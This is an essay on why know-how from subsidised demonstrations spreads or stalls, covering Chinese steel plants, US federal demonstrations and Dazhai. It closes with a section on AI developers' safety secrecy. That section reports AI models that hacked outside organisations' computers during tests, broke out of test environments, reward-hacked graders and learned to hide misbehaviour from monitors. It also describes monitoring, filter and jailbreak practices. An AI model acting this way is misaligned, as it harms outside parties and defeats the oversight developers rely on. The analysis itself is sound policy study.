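These plants are useful for studying why know-how doesn't spread mainly because they barely competed. The state owned all of them, set their output targets and fixed their prices until at least the early 1980s. A trained plant lost no customers by teaching another, and one plant's success didn't push down the price of another's steel. The loss from disclosing know-how was therefore close to zero, and lost sales can't have hidden much learning.

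Plants with Soviet machinery but no training didn't catch up with trained plants that had the same kind of machinery. The gap had reached about 19% within 20 years, before market reforms gave the plants much reason to compete, so trained plants protecting their lead can't be the main reason the others stayed behind. A subsidy that fully compensates a host firm for what it loses by disclosing a method may therefore still leave other firms unable to use the method.

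The shortage of trained people probably explains much of this, since plants needed the few Soviet-trained engineers they had. The Anshan steelworks sent skilled workers to new plants in other regions, but Giorcelli and Li found no evidence that any went to the plants in their comparison. Managers' bonuses also depended on their own plant's results, so lending a good engineer to another plant could have cost them money even without competition.

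Tacit knowledge may be another reason, though an engineer could probably describe a sampling routine in a few pages. Perhaps nobody did, or perhaps the routine was of little use without the rest of the training.

Shared ownership has helped practices spread elsewhere. Bianchi and Giorcelli cite an experiment with 17 Indian textile firms in which some good management practices spread between plants of the same firm. An Indian owner who moved a practice between his plants kept the profit from both. Chinese steel plants formally had one owner, but each operated as a separate firm with its own planning, financial and labour departments.

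Know-how did spread from the trained steel plants along supply chains. The plants' suppliers and customers became more productive, upgraded their technology more and later exported more. Plants that had received only machinery had no such effect. Giorcelli and Li take this as evidence that engineering knowledge produced the gains. But a plant that makes more steel will also buy more coal and sell better materials, so some of the benefit to its trading partners could have come without any learning.

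It is less certain whether unconnected steelmakers learned anything. In the abstract of an earlier version of their paper, Giorcelli and Li claimed both horizontal spillovers, meaning gains for firms in the same industry, and vertical ones along the supply chain. In the 2026 abstract, they mention only complementary establishments. Steel output at plants without Soviet help stayed roughly constant throughout, so anything they learned from the trained plants can't have raised it much.

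Although the projects could teach suppliers something useful, they may have left the local economy as a whole worse off. Giorcelli and Li cite Heblich and colleagues (2022), who compared counties that hosted a project with similar counties that didn't. In the long run, the projects reduced other local production because the host counties had become too specialised.

### What managers told each other at monthly meetings

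In these three programmes, researchers have to infer from business results whether anyone shared know-how. Cai and Szeidl (2018), in *Interfirm Relationships and Business Performance*, came closer to observing it. They randomly assigned 2,820 young Chinese firms either to small groups whose managers met monthly for a year or to a control group without meetings. The meetings raised revenue by 8.1% and also increased profits, borrowing and management scores. These effects persisted a year after the meetings ended.

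Cai and Szeidl also gave useful business information to some of the managers, chosen at random, which let the researchers see who passed it on. Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a register of such experiments, describes the information as details of a new loan product. In their working paper, Cai and Szeidl (2016) reported that managers shared it "particularly when they were not competitors".

This is the clearest evidence here that competition itself makes firms less willing to share. Anybody can explain a loan in a few minutes, so a manager who didn't mention it to a competitor could easily have done so. Absorptive capacity and tacit knowledge hardly affect whether this kind of information spreads. The researchers chose at random who received the information, so they didn't have to worry that well-informed managers happened to be more talkative.

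Steel plants in China failed to learn from each other even though they had almost no customers to lose. In another case, managers withheld information from competitors that was very easy to pass on. A demonstration programme has to deal with both the difficulty of learning and the reluctance to share. Paying hosts may persuade them to talk, but visitors will still need help to use what they hear.

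A competitor that hears about a loan can borrow money and expand a little, but one that learns a better production process could take customers for years. Managers would probably guard a valuable process more closely than they guarded information about the loan, so the experiment is more likely to understate than overstate how much competition discourages sharing.

Not all of the 8.1% came from learning. Managers formed more business partnerships in the monthly groups than at one-off meetings, so some firms will have grown because they found a better supplier or a new customer. That fits what von Hippel heard from steel engineers, who helped people they expected to deal with again. Firms whose managers discussed management, partners or finance improved most in the subject they had discussed. But managers chose what to discuss, and those who raised a subject may already have been planning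 to act on it.

A government could get firms to speak more frankly by grouping them with non-competitors, but this would exclude their rivals, as ZEP's rule for carbon capture plants would have done. Rivals might still learn something later through a shared supplier, as Japanese cotton mills did through Platt. The American and Chinese studies show that know-how reached suppliers, but they don't show whether those suppliers passed it on to competing customers.

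### Who saw what, and what spread

None of these programmes both paid a firm to teach its direct competitors and measured what those competitors learned. The table therefore compares effects on firms that were deliberately helped with effects on firms that had to learn on their own.

| Who could learn, and from what | Were they rivals of the firm they could learn from? | What spread |
|---|---|---|
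| Italian managers who toured American factories (Giorcelli) | Hardly | Management practices; productivity 49.3% above excluded applicants after 15 years |
| Italian firms near participants in the same industry, with no arranged access (Giorcelli) | Many probably were | No significant effect on sales or productivity |
| Suppliers and customers of trained American firms, through ordinary business (Bianchi and Giorcelli) | Mostly not | Practices from two of the three courses; higher productivity |
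| American war contractors near trained firms, with no arranged access (Bianchi and Giorcelli) | Some may have been | No detectable change in practices or performance |
| Chinese steel plants with Soviet machinery and Soviet instructors (Giorcelli and Li) | No | Output 48.7% above plants with machinery alone after 40 years |
| Chinese steel plants with Soviet machinery but no instructors, near or far from trained plants (Giorcelli and Li) | Barely, until the 1980s | Too little to close the gap with trained plants |
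| Suppliers and customers of trained Chinese steel plants (Giorcelli and Li) | Mostly not | Higher productivity, newer technology and more exports |
| Chinese managers at monthly meetings, where some had details of a loan (Cai and Szeidl) | Some were | Information about the loan, particularly between firms that didn't compete |

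## Why many demonstrations change little

A rival may fully understand a demonstrated method and still not adopt it, because it costs too much or because customers don't want what it produces. In that case, a government gains nothing by paying the host to reveal more. Baer and colleagues reached broadly this conclusion in a 1976 study for the US Department of Commerce, which covered 24 federal demonstrations.

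### What 24 American demonstrations had in common

The 24 projects that Baer and colleagues studied all aimed to promote innovations for commercial use, but they otherwise varied widely. They included a nuclear-powered ship, a plant that made protein concentrate from fish, an artificial knee, a dial-a-ride transport service and a system for processing medical claims. Because every project had already found federal money and a willing host, the sample couldn't include methods whose owners had refused to show them.

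A project could succeed by giving others the information they needed to make a decision, by working well at the host's own site, or by being adopted by other organisations. The mechanised refuse truck succeeded mainly at its host's site. The host, the city of Scottsdale in Arizona, paid nearly 40% of the cost, and more than 90% of the public approved of the service.

RAND researchers later reviewed the 1976 results for the Office of Technology Assessment and reported that little or no diffusion followed any project with high technical uncertainty. The 1976 study rated uncertainty as high if nobody had tested a prototype, or if the technology had basic problems that nobody clearly knew how to solve. Where uncertainty was medium or low, at least some diffusion followed, except at the Freeport desalination plant and in projects that ran into institutional trouble. Projects that got more than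 90% of their money from the federal government had a poor chance of spreading. Strict deadlines mostly came from political needs, and no project that had one spread at all or even produced the information that others needed to decide.

Projects also did better when someone outside the federal government had started them, when future suppliers and users helped plan them, and when an industry already existed that could sell the result.

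These features tend to occur together, so 24 cases can't show which of them mattered most. A politician in a hurry, for example, will probably push a technology that isn't ready, and private firms will then refuse to pay for much of it. Sharing the cost may not itself cause success. A firm that puts up 40% of the money has probably concluded that the project will be profitable, and a government can't create that confidence by requiring firms to contribute 40%. But if it asks likely users to contribute and they all decline, the demonstration is probably premature.

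Nuclear power was one of the successes. In the mid-1950s the Atomic Energy Commission began a programme of demonstration reactors, to which it made fixed contributions. The case studies cover two reactors of the period, Yankee and Connecticut Yankee. At first, electric utilities couldn't buy insurance against accident claims. More demonstrations would not have solved that problem, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the damages people could claim. Further demonstrations then helped to persuade private utilities to adopt nuclear power. The utilities already knew how to run large power stations and had established suppliers.

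The failure at Morgantown, West Virginia, was more expensive than most. Small driverless vehicles ran on a fixed track between parts of the university. The technology was a big advance on earlier systems, and the cost rose to more than $60 million even though the engineers cut the system back to save money. The finished system gave little useful information about how closely the vehicles could follow each other, or whether people preferred them to private transport. It probably wouldn't have persuaded city planners, its intended audience, even if it had worked perfectly, because a university campus has little in common with most cities.

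### Was secrecy the obstacle?

Other cities ignored Morgantown even though nobody kept information about it secret. Baer and colleagues thought this was typical. They concluded that information dissemination was "not a serious problem" and that diffusion depended more on market pull, meaning demand from people who already want the product, than on developers or governments pushing it.

Other government advisers reached similar conclusions at about the same time. Arthur D. Little's *Federal Funding of Civilian Research and Development* (1976) points out that research and development is a small part of the total cost of bringing an innovation to market, so federal research money alone changes little in the private sector. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *The Demonstration Project as a Procedure for Accelerating the Application* (1978), a task force made up largely of business executives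 explains that investors want not only good technical performance but also a return that matches the risk and compares well with their other opportunities. For a new source of energy, that return depended above all on its cost compared with the expected price of existing fuels.

The two obstacles can be written in one line. A rival will adopt a method if:

V > C + K

A rival will adopt a method only if its value to the rival, V, exceeds the cost of buying and installing the equipment, C, plus the cost of finding out how to make it work, K. Secrecy raises K. Suppose V is 10 million, C is 6 million, and K is 7 million while the host keeps its method private. The rival won't adopt the method, but it will if disclosure cuts K to 1 million. If V is only 5 million, the rival won't adopt the method even if the host teaches it for free, because the equipment alone costs 6 million.

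Most of the RAND cases seem to have been of the second kind, or had hosts with no competitive reason for secrecy. A city that collects its own refuse doesn't lose customers when another city copies its truck. Electric utilities serve different regions, which is why von Hippel found them so willing to share. The shipyards did have rivals, but the Maritime Administration organised a group of shipbuilders to propose the projects, and engineers from the whole industry could attend the demonstrations. The projects mostly dealt with practical matters such as welding and surface coating. Firms that choose the subjects together will probably leave out whatever gives one of them an advantage.

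Many of the innovations were also products that somebody could sell. A hospital can buy a computer system that analyses electrocardiograms without learning how the program works, so the system can spread while its manufacturer keeps the program secret. A manufacturer that wants to copy a rival's process, however, has to learn how that process works. The study's finding about information is therefore better evidence about reaching buyers than about teaching competitors.

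Firms with the most valuable secrets tend to turn grants down, so their methods would be missing from any sample of completed demonstrations. These cases therefore can't show that secrecy seldom stops adoption. After the First World War, American dye makers wanted to match the Germans but couldn't do it from the patents. The RAND study does show that a government can easily run a demonstration that has no secrecy problem and that nobody copies.

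Firms can also hold back because they can't keep what they learn private. The task force at the U.S. Department of Energy described a company that builds the first plant of its kind, cannot protect its knowledge, and so never recovers the extra cost of going first. Each firm then does best to wait for another to build. A subsidy for the first plant may be enough to get it built, as it might have been for riskier furnaces in Cleveland.

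An official can often identify the obstacle by watching what the host and its rivals do. The signs in the table are inferences from the inequality, and none is conclusive by itself.

| What to look at | If secrecy or missing know-how blocks adoption | If cost or lack of demand blocks adoption |
|---|---|---|
| The host, once the subsidy ends | Keeps using the method, perhaps on a larger scale | Drops it |
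| Rivals | Ask for visits and licences, or hire the host's staff | Ignore even complete published designs |
| The host's customers | Pay enough to make the method profitable | Buy only at a subsidised price |
| What might help | A disclosure duty, instructors, longer visits | Cheaper equipment, changes in taxes or rules, or more research |

The first row is probably the most useful, because the host already has the know-how. Paul Berman and Milbrey McLaughlin, who studied federally supported projects in American schools, found that only 5% of a sample of locally developed projects became permanent. When a school drops its own project, secrecy isn't needed to explain why other schools didn't copy it. The second row is harder to interpret. Few people looked at the British carbon capture reports, but a rival might have ignored them either because it had no use for carbon capture or because it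 expected the important parts to be missing.

Firms are sometimes right not to copy a demonstration. Some American companies offered day care at work, hoping to reduce absenteeism and staff turnover. According to the RAND account for the Office of Technology Assessment, few parents wanted it there, turnover and absenteeism didn't improve, and firms largely abandoned the idea. The trials saved other employers the expense of finding this out themselves.

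The U.S. Department of Energy's task force wanted governments to separate experiments from examples. An experiment should be small, inconspicuous and run by sceptics, because a failure that leads to a better design is a good result. An example comes later, at full scale and with plenty of publicity, to persuade customers. The task force blamed the disappointment of five major federal demonstrations, which should have been run as experiments, largely on pressure to "go public" before the technology was ready.

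### Large plants, falling prices and local politics

A much larger collection of cases suggests that demand is still a common problem. *The valley of death, the technology pork barrel, and public support* (Nemet, Zipperer and Kraus, 2018) examines the case for public money at the stage between a pilot plant and full commercial use, which economists call the valley of death. The paper gives four reasons why private investors often avoid this stage: the investments are large and hard to divide, nobody has proved that the plant will be reliable, future markets are uncertain, and the first firm to invest can't keep much of the benefit from what it learns.

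*Public support for low-carbon demonstrations* (Nemet, 2023) summarises data on 511 demonstration projects, with the same characteristics recorded for each. The projects covered solar thermal electricity, nuclear power, wind power, carbon capture at power stations, carbon capture in industry, steel, cement, synthetic fuels and fuel from plant cellulose. The public share of the cost varied a good deal, even among projects with the same technology. The private share showed no statistically significant trend over time or from one project to the next, although firms might be expected to pay a larger share as a technology matures.

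Scaling up took many plants, each somewhat larger than the last, so that engineers could learn from one before designing the next. Governments that skip steps take a considerable risk. A follow-up study of carbon capture projects, which Nemet quotes, found that each additional million tonnes of yearly capacity raised by nearly 50% the risk that sponsors would end a project or put it on hold.

Market conditions also led sponsors to cancel projects. Oil prices have not risen steadily, as economic theory suggests the price of a limited resource should as it runs out, so substitutes have not reliably become more profitable each year. A synthetic fuel plant that makes sense when oil is expensive can be uneconomic by the time it opens, and the low carbon price similarly undermined Europe's carbon capture projects. Nemet therefore recommends looking for niche markets and spreading the risk across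 several markets. He also recommends sharing the knowledge from each project widely, so he doesn't treat demand as the only problem. His results on costs, plant sizes and prices can't show how often secrecy kept the technology from a rival that wanted it.

Linda Cohen and Roger Noll argued in *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991) that political institutions bias large government projects in predictable ways, so that the projects tend to cost more and achieve less than planned. Officials know less than the firms they fund, avoid risk and face lobbying. A plant brings jobs and contracts to its district whether or not anybody copies it, so the district's elected representatives have good reason to defend it after it has failed. Taxpayers elsewhere each pay too little towards it to make opposing it worthwhile.

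If Cohen and Noll are right, a demonstration's survival is weak evidence that the method works. A plant may still be running after ten years because a senator supports it, and a potential adopter may mistake it for a commercial success.

Governments do sometimes stop failing projects, which answers part of the argument. David Hart compared the Obama administration's energy demonstrations with the older record in *Across the “Second Valley of Death”* (2017) and thought that recent experience was more encouraging. His think tank's summary, ITIF's *U.S. May Need New Agency to Bridge Gap Between Clean Energy R&D* (2017), calls the pork barrel "not inevitable", though still a real possibility for large projects. The cancelled carbon capture projects in Britain and the rest of Europe also suggest that governments and sponsors can abandon large projects quickly. But officials who are willing to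 cancel projects may still have chosen them badly, and Hart found that the administration had sometimes scaled up unproven technologies too fast and been too optimistic about future markets.

Many economists conclude from Cohen and Noll that governments shouldn't pick winners. Nemet asks what happens if the size of the plants, the spillovers and the uncertain markets force governments to choose. If no private firm will build the first low-carbon steelworks, a government that refuses to choose one won't get any. This is a fair argument for trying a project, but it doesn't show that the government will manage it well.

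Hart also saw a drawback in making partners share information. According to ITIF, it may make them less willing to invest in demonstrations, but it speeds up diffusion and increases competition once the technology is on the market. A government that expects strong demand should therefore be more willing to require sharing than one that still doubts whether anybody will buy the product.

### Dazhai, the village that China copied

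A staged demonstration does more harm than a failing plant that politicians keep open, because others copy it believing that it works. Dazhai was a village of about 40 families in the hills of Shanxi province in northern China. Its people had turned many small fields into larger ones by moving soil from the ridges into the gullies and holding it in place with arched stone dams. In 1964 Mao Zedong chose the village as a model of self-reliance, and "Learn from Dazhai" appeared on walls all over the country.

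The claims grew with the campaign. China's prime minister, Hua Guofeng, said that grain output in Shanxi would rise fourfold if every county reached the level of Xiyang, the county around Dazhai. The newspaper report *Top Chinese commune 'a fraud'* recalled his promise in 1980, when the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, turned against the village. The main accusation, according to Bernstein's *TIME* report *Up the Farm*, was that Xiyang had added nearly 300 million pounds of imaginary grain to its figures between 1973 and 1977, or 24% of its real output, and that in one bad year it had added 60%.

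An error of 24% can make a bad investment look good. In a hypothetical village, terraces would raise the annual harvest from 90 tons to 100, but building and maintaining them would take labour worth 20 tons a year, leaving the village 10 tons worse off. If the model village reports 124 tons when it harvests 100, its imitators expect to be 14 tons better off each year, so they build terraces too.

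The critics also accused Dazhai of receiving massive state aid while claiming to be self-reliant. Hidden aid misleads imitators in another way, because they copy the terraces without getting the aid. Seaman Knapp had worried that American farmers would dismiss a government farm because they could see who was paying for it. That scepticism would have protected them, but Chinese villagers had no such warning if Dazhai's aid was secret.

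The truth of these charges is still disputed. Hinton, an American agricultural specialist who had worked in China for 18 years, rejects them in *Mao's Beloved Model Village*. He considered Dazhai's harvests excellent. He believed that the only false figures were some optimistic pre-harvest estimates, and that Deng Xiaoping had Dazhai discredited because he wanted to privatise farming. Hinton was plainly partisan, but so was the *People's Daily*, and he says that nobody could publish a rebuttal. *TIME*'s percentages cover the whole county, so they don't show what one village harvested. *Red tourism in Dazhai* (2025) says that the official stories exaggerated the villagers' feats. Groups still visit the village on study tours.

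Even an honest Dazhai would have been a poor model for much of China, because its method suited steep hills with deep, loose soil. Science for the People's *Earthy Knowledge* cites the historian Judith Shapiro, who collected examples of officials imposing the method on regions with different land. One slogan was to build terraces on flat ground. But Hinton remembered seeing magnificent maize in 1982 on farms that had followed Dazhai, so the method may well have worked on suitable land.

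### Three checks before copying

Dazhai and the American failures suggest three things that a potential adopter should be able to check. The first is the full cost, including grants, cheap loans, free labour and experts lent by the government. A visitor can then work out whether the method would be profitable without that help. Some forms of support make this difficult. A policy group at MIT, cited in the report for the Office of Technology Assessment, warned against loan guarantees because the size of the subsidy is hard to see.

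Somebody who gains nothing from a good result should verify the figures. Foreign scientists toured China in the 1970s and came home with glowing accounts of its farming, according to Science for the People, but a visitor can't tell by looking at a terrace how much grain it produced over five years. An inspector would need the accounts, access to the grain stores and the freedom to publish bad news. Repeating the demonstration at several sites also helps, since it is harder to stage a success in ten places than in one.

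The third check is whether the host resembles the people who might copy it. On the Shirley Highway near Washington, DC, a demonstration reserved lanes for ordinary buses and counted how many commuters used them. Other cities had similar roads into their centres, and some adopted the idea. City planners could learn much more from this than from a demonstration of driverless vehicles on a campus. Distance is a poor guide to whether two places are alike. Bernstein visited two Chinese communes only 100 miles apart, one on a well-watered plain and the other on dry, rocky slopes, where incomes were a third as high.

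All three checks are easier to apply to a village than to a firm with competitors. ZEP wanted to withhold detailed costs from everyone in the European carbon capture programme. An inspector could partly solve this by examining the full accounts and publishing only the total. The third check is more difficult because the firm that most resembles the audience usually competes directly with it and will want a larger subsidy.

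## Which AI safety methods developers keep private

Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Each could benefit from the others' safety methods, but they compete for the same customers. A safety method is a technique or routine that a developer uses to find, prevent or contain harmful behaviour by its systems or misuse of them. In July 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Both companies have since published fairly detailed accounts of their safety methods, which makes it easier to see what they leave out.

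### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Developers are open about which dangers they test for. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. If a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, it reaches the High level, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model that could create new routes to severe harm reaches the Critical level, which also requires safeguards during development. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published policies of this kind.

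Developers keep much of their test material private because a detailed question about a pathogen can itself be dangerous, and because a test loses its value once its answers appear in a model's training data. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by six large developers, has used information its members shared with each other to develop test datasets on biological and cyber risks. In a February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, it said it also wanted to distribute tools too sensitive to publish.

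The idea behind a test is much easier to share than the test itself. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of how badly its models could behave. It has since added a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution to see whether the model breaks the rules. A rival could write its own version from that description.

Outsiders can't always check the results that developers publish. OpenAI has released perplexity figures for its models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and OpenAI has proposed basing industry-wide capability limits on it. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence"), the figures come from the company's internal code, so nobody else can verify them.

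### Training that shapes behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in practice environments and a grader rewards it for success. Models sometimes find a way to collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had been producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to the environments for about a month, and it flagged more than 10% of them as faulty.

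Anthropic also trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Models without that training misbehaved less. A rival can learn from this that faulty environments are dangerous, and roughly how common they were at one company, but it doesn't get the environments or the software that finds the faulty ones.

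In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Safety cases, which the aviation and nuclear industries already use, are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about how risky something is. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that AI agents and human reviewers clean up the training data. It also advises developers to hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the grader, so that the model doesn't learn to disguise its reasoning. These principles are useful, but each developer would have to build its own tools to apply them.

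### Filters, monitors and the protection of weights

Misuse filters check users' prompts and the model's answers, and block prohibited material. Developers describe the filters' purpose in broad terms but don't want to publish ways to get around them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum confidentially exchange collections of jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

Developers do sometimes publish their filters' failures. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed a gap in its bioweapon filters that had lasted eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Other developers could check whether their own contractors bypass filters, and the disclosure doesn't show outside attackers how to do so.

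Developers use monitoring to detect harmful behaviour by the model itself. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) summarises the system OpenAI described in August 2026. Each time the model produces a token (a word or part of one), programs called classifiers read its internal signals and sort its activity as acceptable or suspicious. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

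OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, so a rival can roughly estimate the cost of a similar system. The rival would still need many examples of bad behaviour to train its classifiers and would have to decide how many false alarms its staff could handle.

OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that by November it was monitoring its most advanced models in most settings, inside and outside the company. It had also built a control room that could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* ("OpenAI reveals a near miss with a runaway model").

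A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters. Anthropic lists its protective measures in a few lines. For example, it has cut the number of accounts with standing access to the weights, and its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. It doesn't publish a plan of its network or a list of weak points. Any security specialist would know the listed measures, so a rival may learn more from the size of the effort, which involved moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and pausing most new features.

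### Four reasons for withholding a method

A safety method can have commercial value because it improves the product. Customers will pay for a model that does the task instead of faking it, so a company that knows how to prevent reward hacking has good reason to keep its technique private. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay by a trainee safety researcher, lists this among several motives for withholding safety research. If regulation tightens, a developer may also gain by being the only one that can comply.

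A commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* objected that customers have little reason to pay for a lower risk of catastrophe, because everyone shares that risk and a customer who switches to a safer supplier gets only a tiny part of the benefit. The essayist replied that ordinary faults and catastrophic risks are hard to separate. For example, a model that secretly uses a customer's computers for its own tasks is a nuisance to that customer and also a warning of more serious risks. If the commenter is broadly right, though, commercial secrecy will mostly affect methods that also improve the product, and developers may lose little by disclosing a better bioweapons filter.

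The evidence on motives is mostly anecdotal. The *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former staff told it that the company had grown wary of publishing anything that could help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. A senior Anthropic employee said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. The essayist thinks that more ordinary reasons, such as a lack of time to write papers, probably explain most unpublished safety work.

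Publishing some methods would help attackers. If a developer published its monitoring classifiers, for instance, somebody could test attacks against them until one raised no alerts. The harm would fall mainly on other people, so compensating the developer wouldn't undo it. A large enough grant could even persuade a developer to publish something it should have kept private.

Disclosure can also expose a developer to legal or political trouble. After Anthropic answered questions about its July incidents, the office of US Representative Casar called its answers "troubling on its own terms". Anthropic had said that the first incident went unnoticed for about three months, and that it began to review its records only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. If Anthropic had said less, Casar would have had less to quote, although silence could have looked much worse if the facts had come out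 later.

Competition law is the fourth reason. Rivals that meet to discuss safety could end up agreeing on what to release and when, which may break the law even if they mean well. The Frontier Model Forum worked with its members' lawyers to decide what members could share, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Under the agreement, recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models or improving safeguards.

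The table shows why a subsidy addresses only the commercial reason for keeping a method private. The remedies in the last column are mostly inferred from who would bear the loss.

| Reason for withholding | Who loses if the method gets out | What a subsidy does | What might work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial advantage | The developer | Makes up for lost profit | Payment, or a rule that also binds rivals |
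| Help to attackers | The public | Leaves the danger in place | Sharing only with vetted recipients |
| Legal exposure | The developer | Leaves the liability in place | Legal protection for specified disclosures |
| Competition law | Customers, if sharing turns into collusion | Leaves an unlawful exchange unlawful | Clearance from the authorities and limits on use |

A government would defeat the purpose of fines by paying them for developers. The Frontier Model Forum instead recommends, in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), that taking part in voluntary sharing shouldn't trigger a duty to report to regulators. The Forum's members would benefit from that rule, and if it were too broad, a negligent company could use it to avoid responsibility. A narrower rule could protect what a company tells others about a fault while leaving the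 company responsible for the fault itself.

One method can raise several of these problems at once. A payment might compensate OpenAI for the lead it would lose by sharing its monitoring classifiers, but OpenAI would still need to keep them away from attackers. Money may also help with an obstacle not listed in the table, the time it takes to write up research. If the essayist is right that lack of time explains much of the unpublished work, a modest grant for writing it up could be good value.

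### What developers already share

Developers publish a lot of safety research. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* covers work such as automated searches for the kinds of question that make a model behave out of character. OpenAI has made its monitorability tests available to anyone. These measure how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In September 2026 OpenAI also began a voluntary scheme for reporting misaligned behaviour, and *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* includes six reports.

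OpenAI researchers have disagreed about how free they were to publish. Leo Gao wrote that OpenAI publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk, while Steven Adler, a former employee, recalled pushback on several such projects. Both could be right, since Gao said he might be unusually good at ignoring such pressure.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic, which are direct competitors, ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. But a company can test a rival's model without sharing the test, so each may have learned more about its own model's faults than about the other's testing methods.

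In June 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that they agreed in March 2025 to share: weaknesses in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. These are mostly problems, and the essayist noticed that the published terms didn't seem to cover solutions. The Forum's February 2026 update, though, mentions "enhanced safety protocols" among the things that members had shared.

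The Forum also reports that the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member firms. It hasn't published the agreement, and the evidence of success comes from the Forum, so outsiders can't judge how much members hold back. Members may share jailbreaks readily because a prompt that works on one company's model often works on another's. Von Hippel's steel engineers were similarly open about know-how that wasn't vital to their firms.

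Developers outside the Forum get less information. The Forum plans a trial with other companies that build frontier models, the most capable ones. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. OpenAI's leaders argue that common standards would let careful companies take precautions without falling behind. A standard can require every developer to monitor its models, but companies may still disagree about who should provide the expertise.

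### Could a rival rebuild a method from the documents?

Developers can learn some safety methods just by reading about them. For example, Anthropic advises testers to tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", a change any developer can make in an afternoon. In the July incidents, testers had told the models that there was no connection when there was one, and the models may then have reasoned that the real systems they reached were part of the simulation.

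Organisational rules are nearly as easy to copy. OpenAI's guidelines call for a colleague to write a dissent report that looks for flaws in each safety case, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety rules for AI training"). Any senior leader who reviews the case can veto the training run. A rival could put both rules in its handbook, but it would need leaders willing to use the veto when a launch is late.

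Other methods are harder to reproduce. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving, the model may learn to hide its misbehaviour from the monitor. Anthropic said in its post that it had modified its training monitor to avoid encouraging this, but it didn't explain how, though engineers at rival firms would probably want that detail more than anything else in the post.

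A method may also depend on judgement people acquire through practice. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms, and it is now tightening the criteria. A competitor that copies the checking software could make the same mistake, because its reviewers wouldn't have seen the cases Anthropic's reviewers learned from.

Engineers may never write down the small improvements that make a safety system reliable, because each one seems too minor for a paper. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that the company had not published most of its safety work.

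Published experiments can also be simpler than the work they are meant to inform. When Anthropic used Claude to develop training methods that correct bad behaviour, the faults it targeted were narrower than those in its commercial models. Anthropic also didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks, so a rival that wanted to use the methods in a product would have to find out for itself.

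Publishing rules doesn't prove that a company follows them. Months before the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that staff weren't monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible, according to a *New York Times* report that DT Next carried under the title *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was committed to safety but needed to improve its security faster. Its Preparedness Framework had been public for over a year by then. A competitor that relied on the framework to understand OpenAI's practice would have misjudged how well the company monitored its tests.

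Another developer could fairly test the documents by building a monitor from OpenAI's description and comparing how many real problems its monitor and OpenAI's each missed. Developers with large safety teams would probably do fairly well, because they have enough expertise to fill in many of the gaps. A small company might learn that it needs a monitor but not how to build one.

Researchers can pass on what the documents leave out. A former OpenAI employee told the essayist that breakthroughs tended to "diffuse around informally", presumably in conversation between people at different companies. But in October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had helped run its safety case programme. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

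The three fired researchers defended close work with outside experts in an open letter and warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information, that there had been a further breach of trust, and that it hadn't dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Whichever side is right, OpenAI researchers will probably be more careful about what they tell friends at other labs.

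## What government AI programmes now reveal to rival developers

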